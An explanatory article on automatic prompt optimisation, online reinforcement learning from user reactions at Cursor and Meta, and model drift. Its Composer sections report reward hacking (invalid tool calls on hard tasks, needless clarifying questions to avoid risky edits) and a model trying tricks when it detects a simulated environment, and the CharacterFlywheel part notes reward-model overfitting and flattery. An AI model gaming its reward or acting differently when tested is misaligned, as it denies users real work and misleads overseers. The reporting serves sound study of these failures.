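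Search can also make a system worse. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3 8B scored 36.9% with its original prompt. It scored 28.2% after tuning with a version of GEPA that also merges parts of different prompts, and 30.4% when the search always built on the best-scoring prompt so far. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the merging result to how they divided the budget between merging and rewriting. Another possible reason is that the test used kinds of instruction absent from the training and validation examples. A retailer could have a similar problem if it tuned its system on kettles and mattresses and then started selling plane tickets.

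Results also depend on how much the prompt can still improve. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer open models. On a set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for the first model and from 85.2% to 90.8% for the second. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, although Agrawal and colleagues had gained 20 to 31 points there. But Agrawal's system had to search for its documents, so GEPA could improve its search queries, while Giummarra's models received ten paragraphs that already contained the answer. Giummarra and colleagues attribute the second model's maths gain mainly to complete answers in a form the scorer could read, rather than to better maths.

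A person can read GEPA's prompts but can't always predict their effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the search to find harmless-looking additions that lowered the score. Adding trivia about honey and the length of the Nile to a maths prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model had mostly stopped writing its final answer and instead copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction.

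### ACE

When a language model rewrites a whole prompt, it can delete useful information added in earlier rounds. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model keeps notes and repeatedly rewrites them. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes.

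ACE, Zhang and colleagues' method, instead keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, and counts of how often it helped or did harm. A language model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts the task and marks which entries were useful or misleading. As the Reflector, it draws lessons from the attempt, and as the Curator, it turns them into a few new or revised entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. At the retailer, adding an entry about cracked kettles would not change the mattress entry.

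On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE took under three hours, and GEPA took about fifteen. On two financial tasks, ACE raised the average from 69.1% to 81.9%, and GEPA raised it to 72.5%. ACE still reached 55.1% on AppWorld without the Reflector and with only one pass through the examples. A playbook makes every request longer, but providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In one test with GPT-5.1, this discount cut the cost of input by 83%.

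ACE is fast partly because it skips GEPA's validation step and adds entries without first checking that they raise the score. It therefore depends heavily on the feedback the Reflector receives. On AppWorld, ACE reached 57.2% even without the correct answers, because the execution results showed whether the agent's code ran or failed. FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents, gives no such signal. When ACE updated its playbook there as it worked, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers and fell to 67.3% without them. The retailer's assistant is closer to FiNER, because no error message appears when it applies the wrong refund rule.

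*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also searches over the procedure for building the context, which ACE keeps fixed. It reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE and reaching higher accuracy, but this comparison uses accuracy on the training examples, which is weak evidence of accuracy on new requests.

### Searching over models

An optimiser can also search for a cheaper model. NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* describes the Data Flywheel Blueprint, a template for doing this. The software collects the requests and answers of a large model in production, sorts them by task and removes duplicates. It then tests each smaller model in three ways: unchanged, with worked examples from real traffic in its prompt, and after fine-tuning an adapter on the large model's answers. A judge scores the results, and developers can move the best candidate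 into production.

In NVIDIA's demonstration, a customer-service assistant used a 70-billion-parameter model to choose which tool to call. A fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model reached 98% of the larger model's accuracy and ran on one graphics processor instead of two. NVIDIA generated the customer requests artificially, so they may have been more uniform than real ones.

The blueprint treats the large model's answers as correct, so it needs no human labels. But this search can find only a cheaper system, not a more accurate one, because a small model that chooses the right tool is marked wrong wherever the large model chose the wrong one. NVIDIA's sample settings also use only 20 examples for evaluation. A model that gets 19 of them right scores 95%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

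Macroscope, a company that makes an automated code reviewer, searches over the model, the prompt and the parameters together. This makes sense if prompts written for one model often don't suit another, as Dropbox found. Macroscope limits the size of each edit and scores candidates on more than 500 labelled bugs, with each bug counting five times as much as one in the severity tier below.

These weights direct the search towards the bugs that matter most, but they also make the score noisier. If 500 bugs were spread evenly over four tiers, the top tier would carry 80% of the weight, and the score would be about as reliable as an unweighted one from 190 bugs. Macroscope runs the search only when a new model comes out or when it adds a programming language, so it chooses configurations using the same bugs less often than a daily loop would.

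### A loop that runs until it passes

GEPA compares candidates until its budget runs out. The loop in OpenAI's tutorial on summarising pharmaceutical documents stops at the first prompt that reaches a target. In the tutorial's text, the target is an average score across the four graders, for example 0.8, and a language model can rewrite the prompt up to ten times before the loop alerts engineers.

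The published code is looser. It allows three attempts on each section of the document. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or their average score reaches 0.85. If all three attempts fail, the code prints a message and continues with the latest rewrite, which no grader has scored.

OpenAI published the log of a run on five of the document's roughly 70 sections. The table gives the version of the prompt and its average score at each attempt:

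| Section | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | v0: 0.805, failed | v1: 0.720, failed | v2: 0.762, passed |
| 7.2 | v2: 0.612, failed | v3: 0.915, passed | |
| 3.2.P.2.1 | v3: 0.684, failed | v4: 0.684, failed | v5: 0.920, passed |
| 3.2.P.2.2 | v5: 0.737, passed | | |
| 3.2.P.2.3 | v5: 0.750, passed | | |

The log is not enough to establish OpenAI's conclusion that the loop worked. The original prompt, v0, averaged 0.805 on the one section it was run on, and the final prompt, v5, averaged 0.802 on three others. The loop never ran both on the same section. OpenAI also describes choosing the prompt with the highest total score, which favours prompts that were run on more sections.

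The final prompt is strange for a summariser because it forbids the model to paraphrase, summarise or omit anything, and demands output identical to the source in content and structure. One cause is that OpenAI instructed the rewriting model to write prompts that preserve all information without paraphrasing. The graders also reward copying. A copy of the source scores well on chemical names, on similarity to the source and with a judge that checks for completeness. It scores badly only on length, and a summary can fail the length grader and still pass overall. The last section scored exactly 0.750, which is what a word-for-word copy of a long section would earn with full marks from three graders and none for length. OpenAI doesn't publish the separate scores, so other combinations are possible.

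In a second run, which also compared models, the log records an evaluation timing out and then the prompt passing. The code calculates the pass rate from whichever grader results have arrived, so a single favourable result could be enough for a prompt to pass.

OpenAI then ran GEPA on the same task and says the resulting prompt is more robust because GEPA trained on one dataset and validated on another. In the code, however, the validation sections are also in the training set. The score rose from 0.218 to 0.235 on three sections. The winning prompt asks for summaries of about 60 words, which would score 0.8 for length, below the length grader's passing threshold of 0.85. OpenAI wrote this as a tutorial and advises having a person approve new prompts in real use.

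Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, argue against automating this work too early. Writing a prompt makes people work out what they want, while an optimiser only raises the score on a measure that someone has already defined. OpenAI's summariser supports their argument, because neither the graders nor the rewriting instruction settled which details a summary may leave out. Someone writing that prompt by hand would soon have had to decide this.

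Retrying until a rewrite passes also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If each were no better than the original but had a 30% chance of passing, at least one of ten rewrites would pass 97% of the time.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Trying many candidates improves a search. In an experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), an optimiser that scored five rewrites and chose the best did clearly better on a set of logic puzzles than one that accepted every rewrite without scoring it. Scoring a single rewrite and rejecting it if it was worse brought no significant improvement. The gain seems to have come mainly from more chances to find a good prompt, not from blocking bad ones. However, trying more candidates also makes it more likely that the best score is partly due to luck.

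Suppose the retailer scores 50 candidates on 200 examples, and all of them would handle 80% of requests correctly in the long run. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 6 points. The retailer will see a winning score of 86% from a candidate that is no better than the other 49. This effect, often called the winner's curse, happens even if nobody trains the model, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out.

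In practice the errors are not independent, because all the candidates answer the same 200 examples. If those examples happen to be easy, every score goes up and no candidate gains an advantage. Only examples that one candidate gets right and another gets wrong can change the ranking, and rewrites of the same prompt usually agree on most examples. If any two candidates disagree in this way on a share *d* of *n* examples, the best of 50 will look better than it is by about

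2.25 × √(*d* / 2*n*)

For the retailer's 200 examples, this gives:

| Share of examples on which two candidates disagree | Average excess of the best of 50 |
|---|---|
| 32% (independent errors) | 6.4 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 2% | 1.6 points |

Sharing the examples therefore reduces the error but does not remove it. The error also shrinks more slowly than the disagreement. If the disagreement falls to a sixteenth of its original level, a quarter of the excess remains.

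Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops where a model wrote four new versions of its own instruction each round, and the best replaced the current one if it scored higher. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting banking enquiries, and solving school maths problems. In some runs, they also scored every candidate on 600 examples that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. At that stage, a loop is choosing mostly among harmful changes, so a high score is often due to luck.

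By the end of a run, the loop's score on its own examples was 13 to 20 points above its true accuracy with 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. Hu and Tang also tested existing optimisers with 16 validation examples, and found that validation scores overstated the gains by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2. The GEPA results given earlier aren't affected, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test sets. But the score that GEPA displays during a search isn't a reliable forecast of accuracy on new examples.

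Giummarra and colleagues report two searches that each raised the same model's validation score on the maths problems by six points. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 examples, and most of its gain carried over to new problems. SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a written skill, made 20 comparisons on 50 examples, and its gain shrank to 0.4 points on new problems. The researchers simulated both searches with candidates that were no better than the original, so that any gain came from luck. Six points was more than the gain in 95% of the GEPA simulations, but slightly less than the typical gain in the SkillOpt simulations. In another run, one SkillOpt edit raised the score on the selection examples by almost 16 points but lowered it on new ones by 3.

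Some of the gain on validation examples usually carries over to new ones. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on new ones, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation examples, nine also improved on the new ones.

Small sets of examples can hide real differences between prompts as well as show false ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 others.

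Luck may also stall a search. If the current prompt scored five points too high by luck on the loop's examples, a new prompt that is truly three points better can score lower and be rejected. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause. To counter this, they tried drawing new examples for every round in one setting, but the final result didn't improve. Stricter statistical tests for accepting a change did no better over whole runs than keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Using more examples helped the loop find better prompts for sorting questions, but not for maths.

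### What a held-out set corrects

A held-out set makes the reported gain more accurate even if it doesn't improve the search. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 fresh examples removed the average overstatement of the gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The retailer's 200 held-out traces are better than 64 but still too few to measure small gains. If the old and new prompts get different scores on 10% of requests, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 2.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, the retailer would need about 2,000 traces, or ten days' worth. A retailer that releases a new prompt every day can't check each one this precisely. It could instead compare today's prompt with the one from ten days ago, using traces that no search has used.

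A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the retailer rejects a winner because of its held-out score, searches again and tests the next winner on the same 200 traces, it is using those traces to choose. After 50 such tries, it is again picking the best of 50. Production loops have an advantage over benchmarks because new requests arrive every day and can replace the used traces, but labeling them costs money.

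How the operator splits the data also matters. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an optimiser that copied answers word for word into the prompt, which was discovered by testing on a held-out set with different topics. GEPA's standard instructions could lead to similar copying, since they tell the rewriting model to include every specialised fact it can find in the examples. This would add the mattress rule to the retailer's prompt, along with details that apply only to a single order.

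If a faulty batch of kettles leads to forty complaints, a random split will put some of the complaints in the training traces and some in the held-out set. A prompt that only mentions kettles could then score as well as one that handles every kind of damaged goods. The retailer would notice the difference if it instead held out all traces about certain products, or all traces from the most recent days.

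## What changes when user reactions retrain the model?

The retailer's search for a better prompt depends on traces that cost money to label. Users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and a busy product generates enough of them to retrain the model's weights. Cursor first did this with Tab, a feature of its code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of which suggestions people accept.

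Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how a key press becomes a reward, the number that reinforcement learning tries to raise. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

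Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

A policy gradient method turns these rewards into weight changes. The model chooses partly at random, so in similar situations it sometimes makes a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. For each choice, the training software works out how to nudge every weight so that the same choice becomes more likely, multiplies that nudge by the reward, and averages over many requests:

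weight change ∝ average of [reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)]

Here π is the probability the model assigned to the action it took. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance receives an average reward of 0.15, so training makes the model show it more often. One with a 10% chance receives an average of −0.15, so the model learns to show it less often.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, unwanted suggestions fell by about 30%. Jain doesn't say how Cursor compared the two models.

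RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the method. The team lacked a large enough service to test it on users, so it trained a small code-completion model with a judge in place of programmers. The judge's average score for the model on 1,000 test examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while a model about twenty times larger scored 6.5. But the team had trained the small model to score well with the same judge, so programmers might not have noticed any improvement.

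### Why the data must be fresh

The formula works only if the actions came from the version being updated. Training on such data is called on-policy learning. Suppose an update makes Tab stop offering long rewrites and start offering short ones. The old log is full of rejected long rewrites and contains few short ones, so training on it again would discourage rewrites that Tab no longer offers and give little information about the ones it does. To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next batch took 1.5 to 2 hours. Because release is a step in the training, users encounter the intermediate versions as well as the finished one.

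*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's test of fresh training data for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the model trained on the fresher data.

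A reward model can also go out of date. Meta uses one to predict which of two replies a trained annotator would prefer. A version trained on data up to late September 2024 was right only 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, on annotators' live chats from the next three batches, which ran to the end of December.

Even fresh reactions are noisy. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that in a simulation a model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the software compares the attempts. A real user makes a request once and sees one answer. If she is unhappy with it, her reaction doesn't show whether the answer was poor or the task was hard, and this noise averages out only over very large batches. The invented retailer would struggle to collect batches that large, because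 it gets only 100,000 requests a day, a number Tab handles in about 22 seconds.

### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, which can edit many files and run commands. Training on user reactions comes last. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), most of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. The main reward is for good solutions, with smaller ones for coding style and communication. A penalty for time and effort rises steeply at first and then flattens, because users mind an extra step more on a quick job than on a long one. Engineers watch for unwanted habits and occasionally add rewards to correct them. For example, Composer at one point began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another used only the terminal.

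Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, told Sequoia Capital that a model has to be good before this last stage, because people won't use a bad one and so won't generate any feedback. Failed attempts in production also give customers bad answers, instead of just wasting some computing time as they would in a simulation.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the production loop in March 2026:

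1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and software distils billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. The training software calculates a change to all the model's weights.
3. Evaluation suites check the new checkpoint for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting again.

The cycle takes about five hours. One of the suites in step 3 is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its requests are short and vague, with a median of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. CursorBench is therefore closer to real work than those benchmarks, though Cursor's engineers may ask for different things than its customers do. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person looks at the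 results before a checkpoint goes live.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures are also closely related to the reward, so these results mainly confirm that training improved what it was designed to improve.

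A model could also improve these figures by doing less. Suppose Composer makes 700 edits and users keep 560 of them, or 80%. If it stops attempting the 100 riskiest edits, of which users would have kept 50, it makes 600 edits and users keep 510, or 85%. The measure rises by five points, but users lose 50 edits they wanted. Latency would probably fall as well, because asking a question instead is quicker than writing code. Something like this happened to Composer, and Cursor doesn't say whether the A/B tests came before or after the fix.

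### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Composer can learn to make more broken calls even if they earn no reward. Suppose that on some hard task it makes a proper attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Most of the proper attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the share of broken calls can grow, and because the software discards those calls, training never penalizes them. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how anyone noticed it.

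The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, so no single question was evidence of a fault. A reward like the simplified one for Tab would have limited the drop in edits, because skipping an edit with a better than 25% chance of acceptance lowers the expected reward. Composer's reward had a quirk, which Cursor doesn't explain, that kept the incentive to avoid edits from ever reversing. Unchecked, the editing rate would have dropped sharply, but Cursor caught the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

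Both hacks depended on an outcome that the reward left out. The retailer could make the same mistake by excluding every conversation that the assistant passes to staff, on the grounds that the assistant didn't finish it. Training would then favour passing staff any case that might go badly.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, with no check outside the benchmark. Real users are less forgiving because they want working code, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

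Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes detect a simulated environment, and that it then tries tricks it doesn't use in production. Training on live sessions removes this gap between training and production.

But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and it failed in both of the cases they describe. Anyone who got a broken tool call on a hard task was probably dissatisfied, but the software discarded the example. People who got needless questions could complain, but the reward still favoured the questions. Engineers discovered this second hack through the editing rate, which they were monitoring separately.

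Users also miss some failures, as Shopify's merchants did, and this loop depends on them noticing quickly because most feedback on an edit arrives within an hour. If an attacker finds a security hole in an edit six months later, the programmer has already kept the edit without complaint and the loop has recorded a success. The loop also records a success when a programmer accepts code without reading it. Training on such reactions favours code that looks right, and more users wouldn't correct this because they would tend to miss the same flaws. Cursor could measure the problem by having engineers review a random sample of kept edits without knowing which model version wrote them.

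Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks grow longer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew. Longer tasks also make it harder to identify which step earned the reward. In describing Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor says this is increasingly difficult because a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It introduced text feedback aimed at particular parts of the work.

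Data from Cursor's users now helps train more than Cursor's own model. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI for work that includes programming, finance and law. It says the model learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real sessions between developers and agents.

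### CharacterFlywheel

Meta's characters are meant for conversation, so Meta has no equivalent of a kept edit. It optimises engagement, which it measures by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in a test week on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the total engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engaged at all.

Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. It compared each of the other eight with the existing version in a week-long A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. The last two columns of the table below show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's, first on users' conversations and then on internal testers'. An asterisk marks a change whose margin of error excludes zero.

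| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, users' chats | Preferred, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

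Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight improved both breadth and depth. Their figures show that only six did, since V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Four improved both by more than the margin of error.

V12 was the clear failure. It scored higher than any other version on users' conversations, but active users engaged less. On internal testers' conversations, the reward model preferred the old version. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to the reward model, pushing V12 towards replies that received high but unreliable scores. Their new rule is to keep the preference rate below 65%, ideally around 60%.

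The rule fits the figures poorly. V11 and V14 both exceeded the 65% limit on users' conversations and were among the best versions, and V14 came after Meta had adopted the rule. The internal column is a better guide. The three versions that scored about 50% or less there are the three without a clear gain in breadth, and the five that scored above 57% all gained. Eight versions are too few to establish this, and a pattern found afterwards may be due to chance. It would make sense, though, because the internal conversations were less similar to the traffic that V12 had overfitted to, much like a held-out set on different topics.

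The internal testers are contractors, user researchers and content specialists who chat with each finished version. Some mildly provoke a character to see whether it keeps to its description, then mark the replies that break it and write better ones. Meta could not have identified which replies to correct from engagement figures alone. The share of replies that broke instructions, as scored by a judge, fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

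A new version also has to pass automated safety tests and a red-team review, in which people try to provoke harmful output. Meta has time for these checks because it releases a version about once a month. Nie and colleagues don't report how many problems the checks caught. The engagement measures can't identify harm, because a user who enjoys chatting every day raises them as much as one who has become dependent on it.

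Meta also considered using reactions directly as a reward, as Cursor does, and decided against it. It had trained models to predict five of them, including whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found several biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours wordy answers over questions.
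- Users tend to give a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, so the signal favours flattery, a fault that OpenAI had also found in ChatGPT.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict the reaction from the type of conversation without assessing the reply.
- The predictions depend too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

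Because of the first bias, a thumbs-up reward would have produced too few clarifying questions. Cursor's reward for Composer also came from real users, but it produced too many. Meta instead takes its main reward from the annotators' preferences. It uses two of the predicted reactions, continuing and thumbs-up, only to help choose which candidate replies become training examples.

### Reading and undoing a weight change

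Reviewers can read changes to a prompt but not changes to a model's weights, partly because the weight changes are so large. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that a full copy of the model's weights takes up about a terabyte, and that the changes from one training step might be twenty times smaller, or about 50 gigabytes. Training also makes the prompt less informative. Cassano said that Cursor gives Composer a prompt, but that he thinks it could do its task without one, so a reviewer who read only the prompt would miss much of what determines its behaviour.

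People can still read the code that calculates the reward. A reviewer might have predicted Composer's first hack from the discarding rule by asking what would happen if the model produced invalid tool calls more often. Reading the code isn't always enough, however. Meta removed all emojis from the text that its reward model scored so that they couldn't affect the score, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues explain that a model copies the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and that training can amplify this.

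An operator who has kept the old checkpoint can undo a weight change quickly, but loses everything the model has learned since. If the habit of asking needless questions had built up over 40 checkpoints, going back to the version before it began would discard more than eight days of other improvements. Cursor instead changed the reward and let further training reduce the habit. With a prompt, the retailer can delete the line that caused trouble and keep the rest.

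Weight changes can also alter behaviour unintentionally. Between V8 and V14, the scores of Meta's characters on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, while their scores on most other general benchmarks held steady or rose. Both versions scored 76.2% on HumanEval, another programming test, so the drop may reflect how they format answers more than a loss of skill. Some versions replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. Meta reduced such failures from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases after collecting extra training examples and correcting the reward model. It also mixes some of the original model's training data into the training of each new version to preserve general abilities.

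A prompt change can have side effects too, as Microsoft found when its rule about travel costs broke the exception for emergencies. But the operator can remove the new sentence and rerun the same cases to see whether the fault disappears. Finding the cause of a fault after a weight change can mean retraining the model without the suspected data or reward.

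## How does the loop handle drift, and when does it cause drift?

A tuning loop learns from past requests and applies the result to future ones, so it depends on the two being alike. Suppose the retailer's reported success rate falls from 85% to 82% in a week when nobody changed the configuration. Customers may have started making harder requests, or the supplier may have changed the model without changing its name. The judge may have become stricter. If staff grade some of the answers, their standards may also have changed.

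These causes call for different repairs. A loop that mistakes a stricter judge for a worse assistant will rewrite a prompt that had nothing wrong with it. The retailer can tell the causes apart by letting one thing vary at a time:

| What may have moved | Check | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The requests | Compare the mix of topics, languages and lengths with an earlier month's | The way of sorting requests |
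| The supplier's model | Rerun the same stored requests every day | Requests and configuration |
| The judge | Have the current judge re-score old answers that people have labelled | Requests, answers and human labels |
| People's standard | Have people grade old answers again without seeing their earlier grades | Requests and answers |

### Changes in the requests

If damage claims grow from 5% to 8% of traffic, and the assistant gets 70% of them right and 90% of everything else, its success rate falls from 89% to 88.4% even though it handles each kind of request as well as before. Comparing the two months' topics would reveal this shift, but not a change in the correct answer. For example, if the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, customers may send much the same messages, and only fresh labels will show that the old decisions are now wrong.

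Drift in requests is hard to separate from overfitting. For example, a system at the Chinese logistics company SF Express decides appeals over liability for damaged parcels, using rules that a person revised daily for 22 days. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.6% accuracy on the cases used to develop the rules and 76.8% on cases from a recent week. But accuracy was only 77.3% on a held-out set collected just before the 22 days began, so most of the gap probably comes from fitting the rules to the development cases. The remaining half-point difference between the held-out set and the recent week is well within the margin of error. Approving every appeal would have scored 74.6% on the recent week.

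A better sign of drift was the share of cases that the rules left unsettled. The team sent these cases to a language model, and they made up 15.6% of the held-out set and 19.7% of the recent week, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An operator can count them without labels. Zha and colleagues also warn against comparing scores from different test sets. Most of the apparent fall in their system's accuracy, from 81.1% to 77.3%, came from switching sets, since the current version scores 79.6% on the original set.

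### Changes in the supplier's model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that OpenAI had openly labelled these as different versions. The study therefore shows that an upgrade can break a task that used to work, but not that suppliers change models without notice.

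Chauvin and colleagues looked directly for unannounced changes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each an address where a supplier serves one model, and asked for one token in reply. They compared the average log probabilities from one set of 24 replies with those from the next. Because these averages fluctuate even when the model stays the same, the team flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

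Monitoring found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of just under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No supplier confirmed a change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Detecting a change also doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

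The test is cheap, at about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, return the numbers it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies and searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model alters the output. Its developers ran it on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) objects that an operator may have to find new inputs after each change, and uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts instead.

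The retailer would still need its own probes, because a shift in the reply to "x" wouldn't show whether its refund decisions had changed. It could first measure how many decisions differ through randomness alone, then rerun 200 stored requests every day and count how many decisions differ from the day before. It would need many probes because a fault may affect only some requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a supplier's routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. At that rate, a single probe would miss the fault 84% of the time, while twenty independent probes would all miss it about 3% of the time.

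### Changes in the judge

When an operator replaces the judge with a newer model, the new scores may not match the old ones. In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded the same 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and scores shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than its predecessor. If a loop switched to the new Nova judge on the day it released a new prompt, the increase caused by the judge would look like an improvement from the prompt.

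A newer judge isn't predictably harsher, either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma looked stricter on a specially built test set, but not clearly stricter on ordinary proposals. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, yet it wrote a different and relevant justification for each, so someone who read only the justifications would not have noticed a problem.

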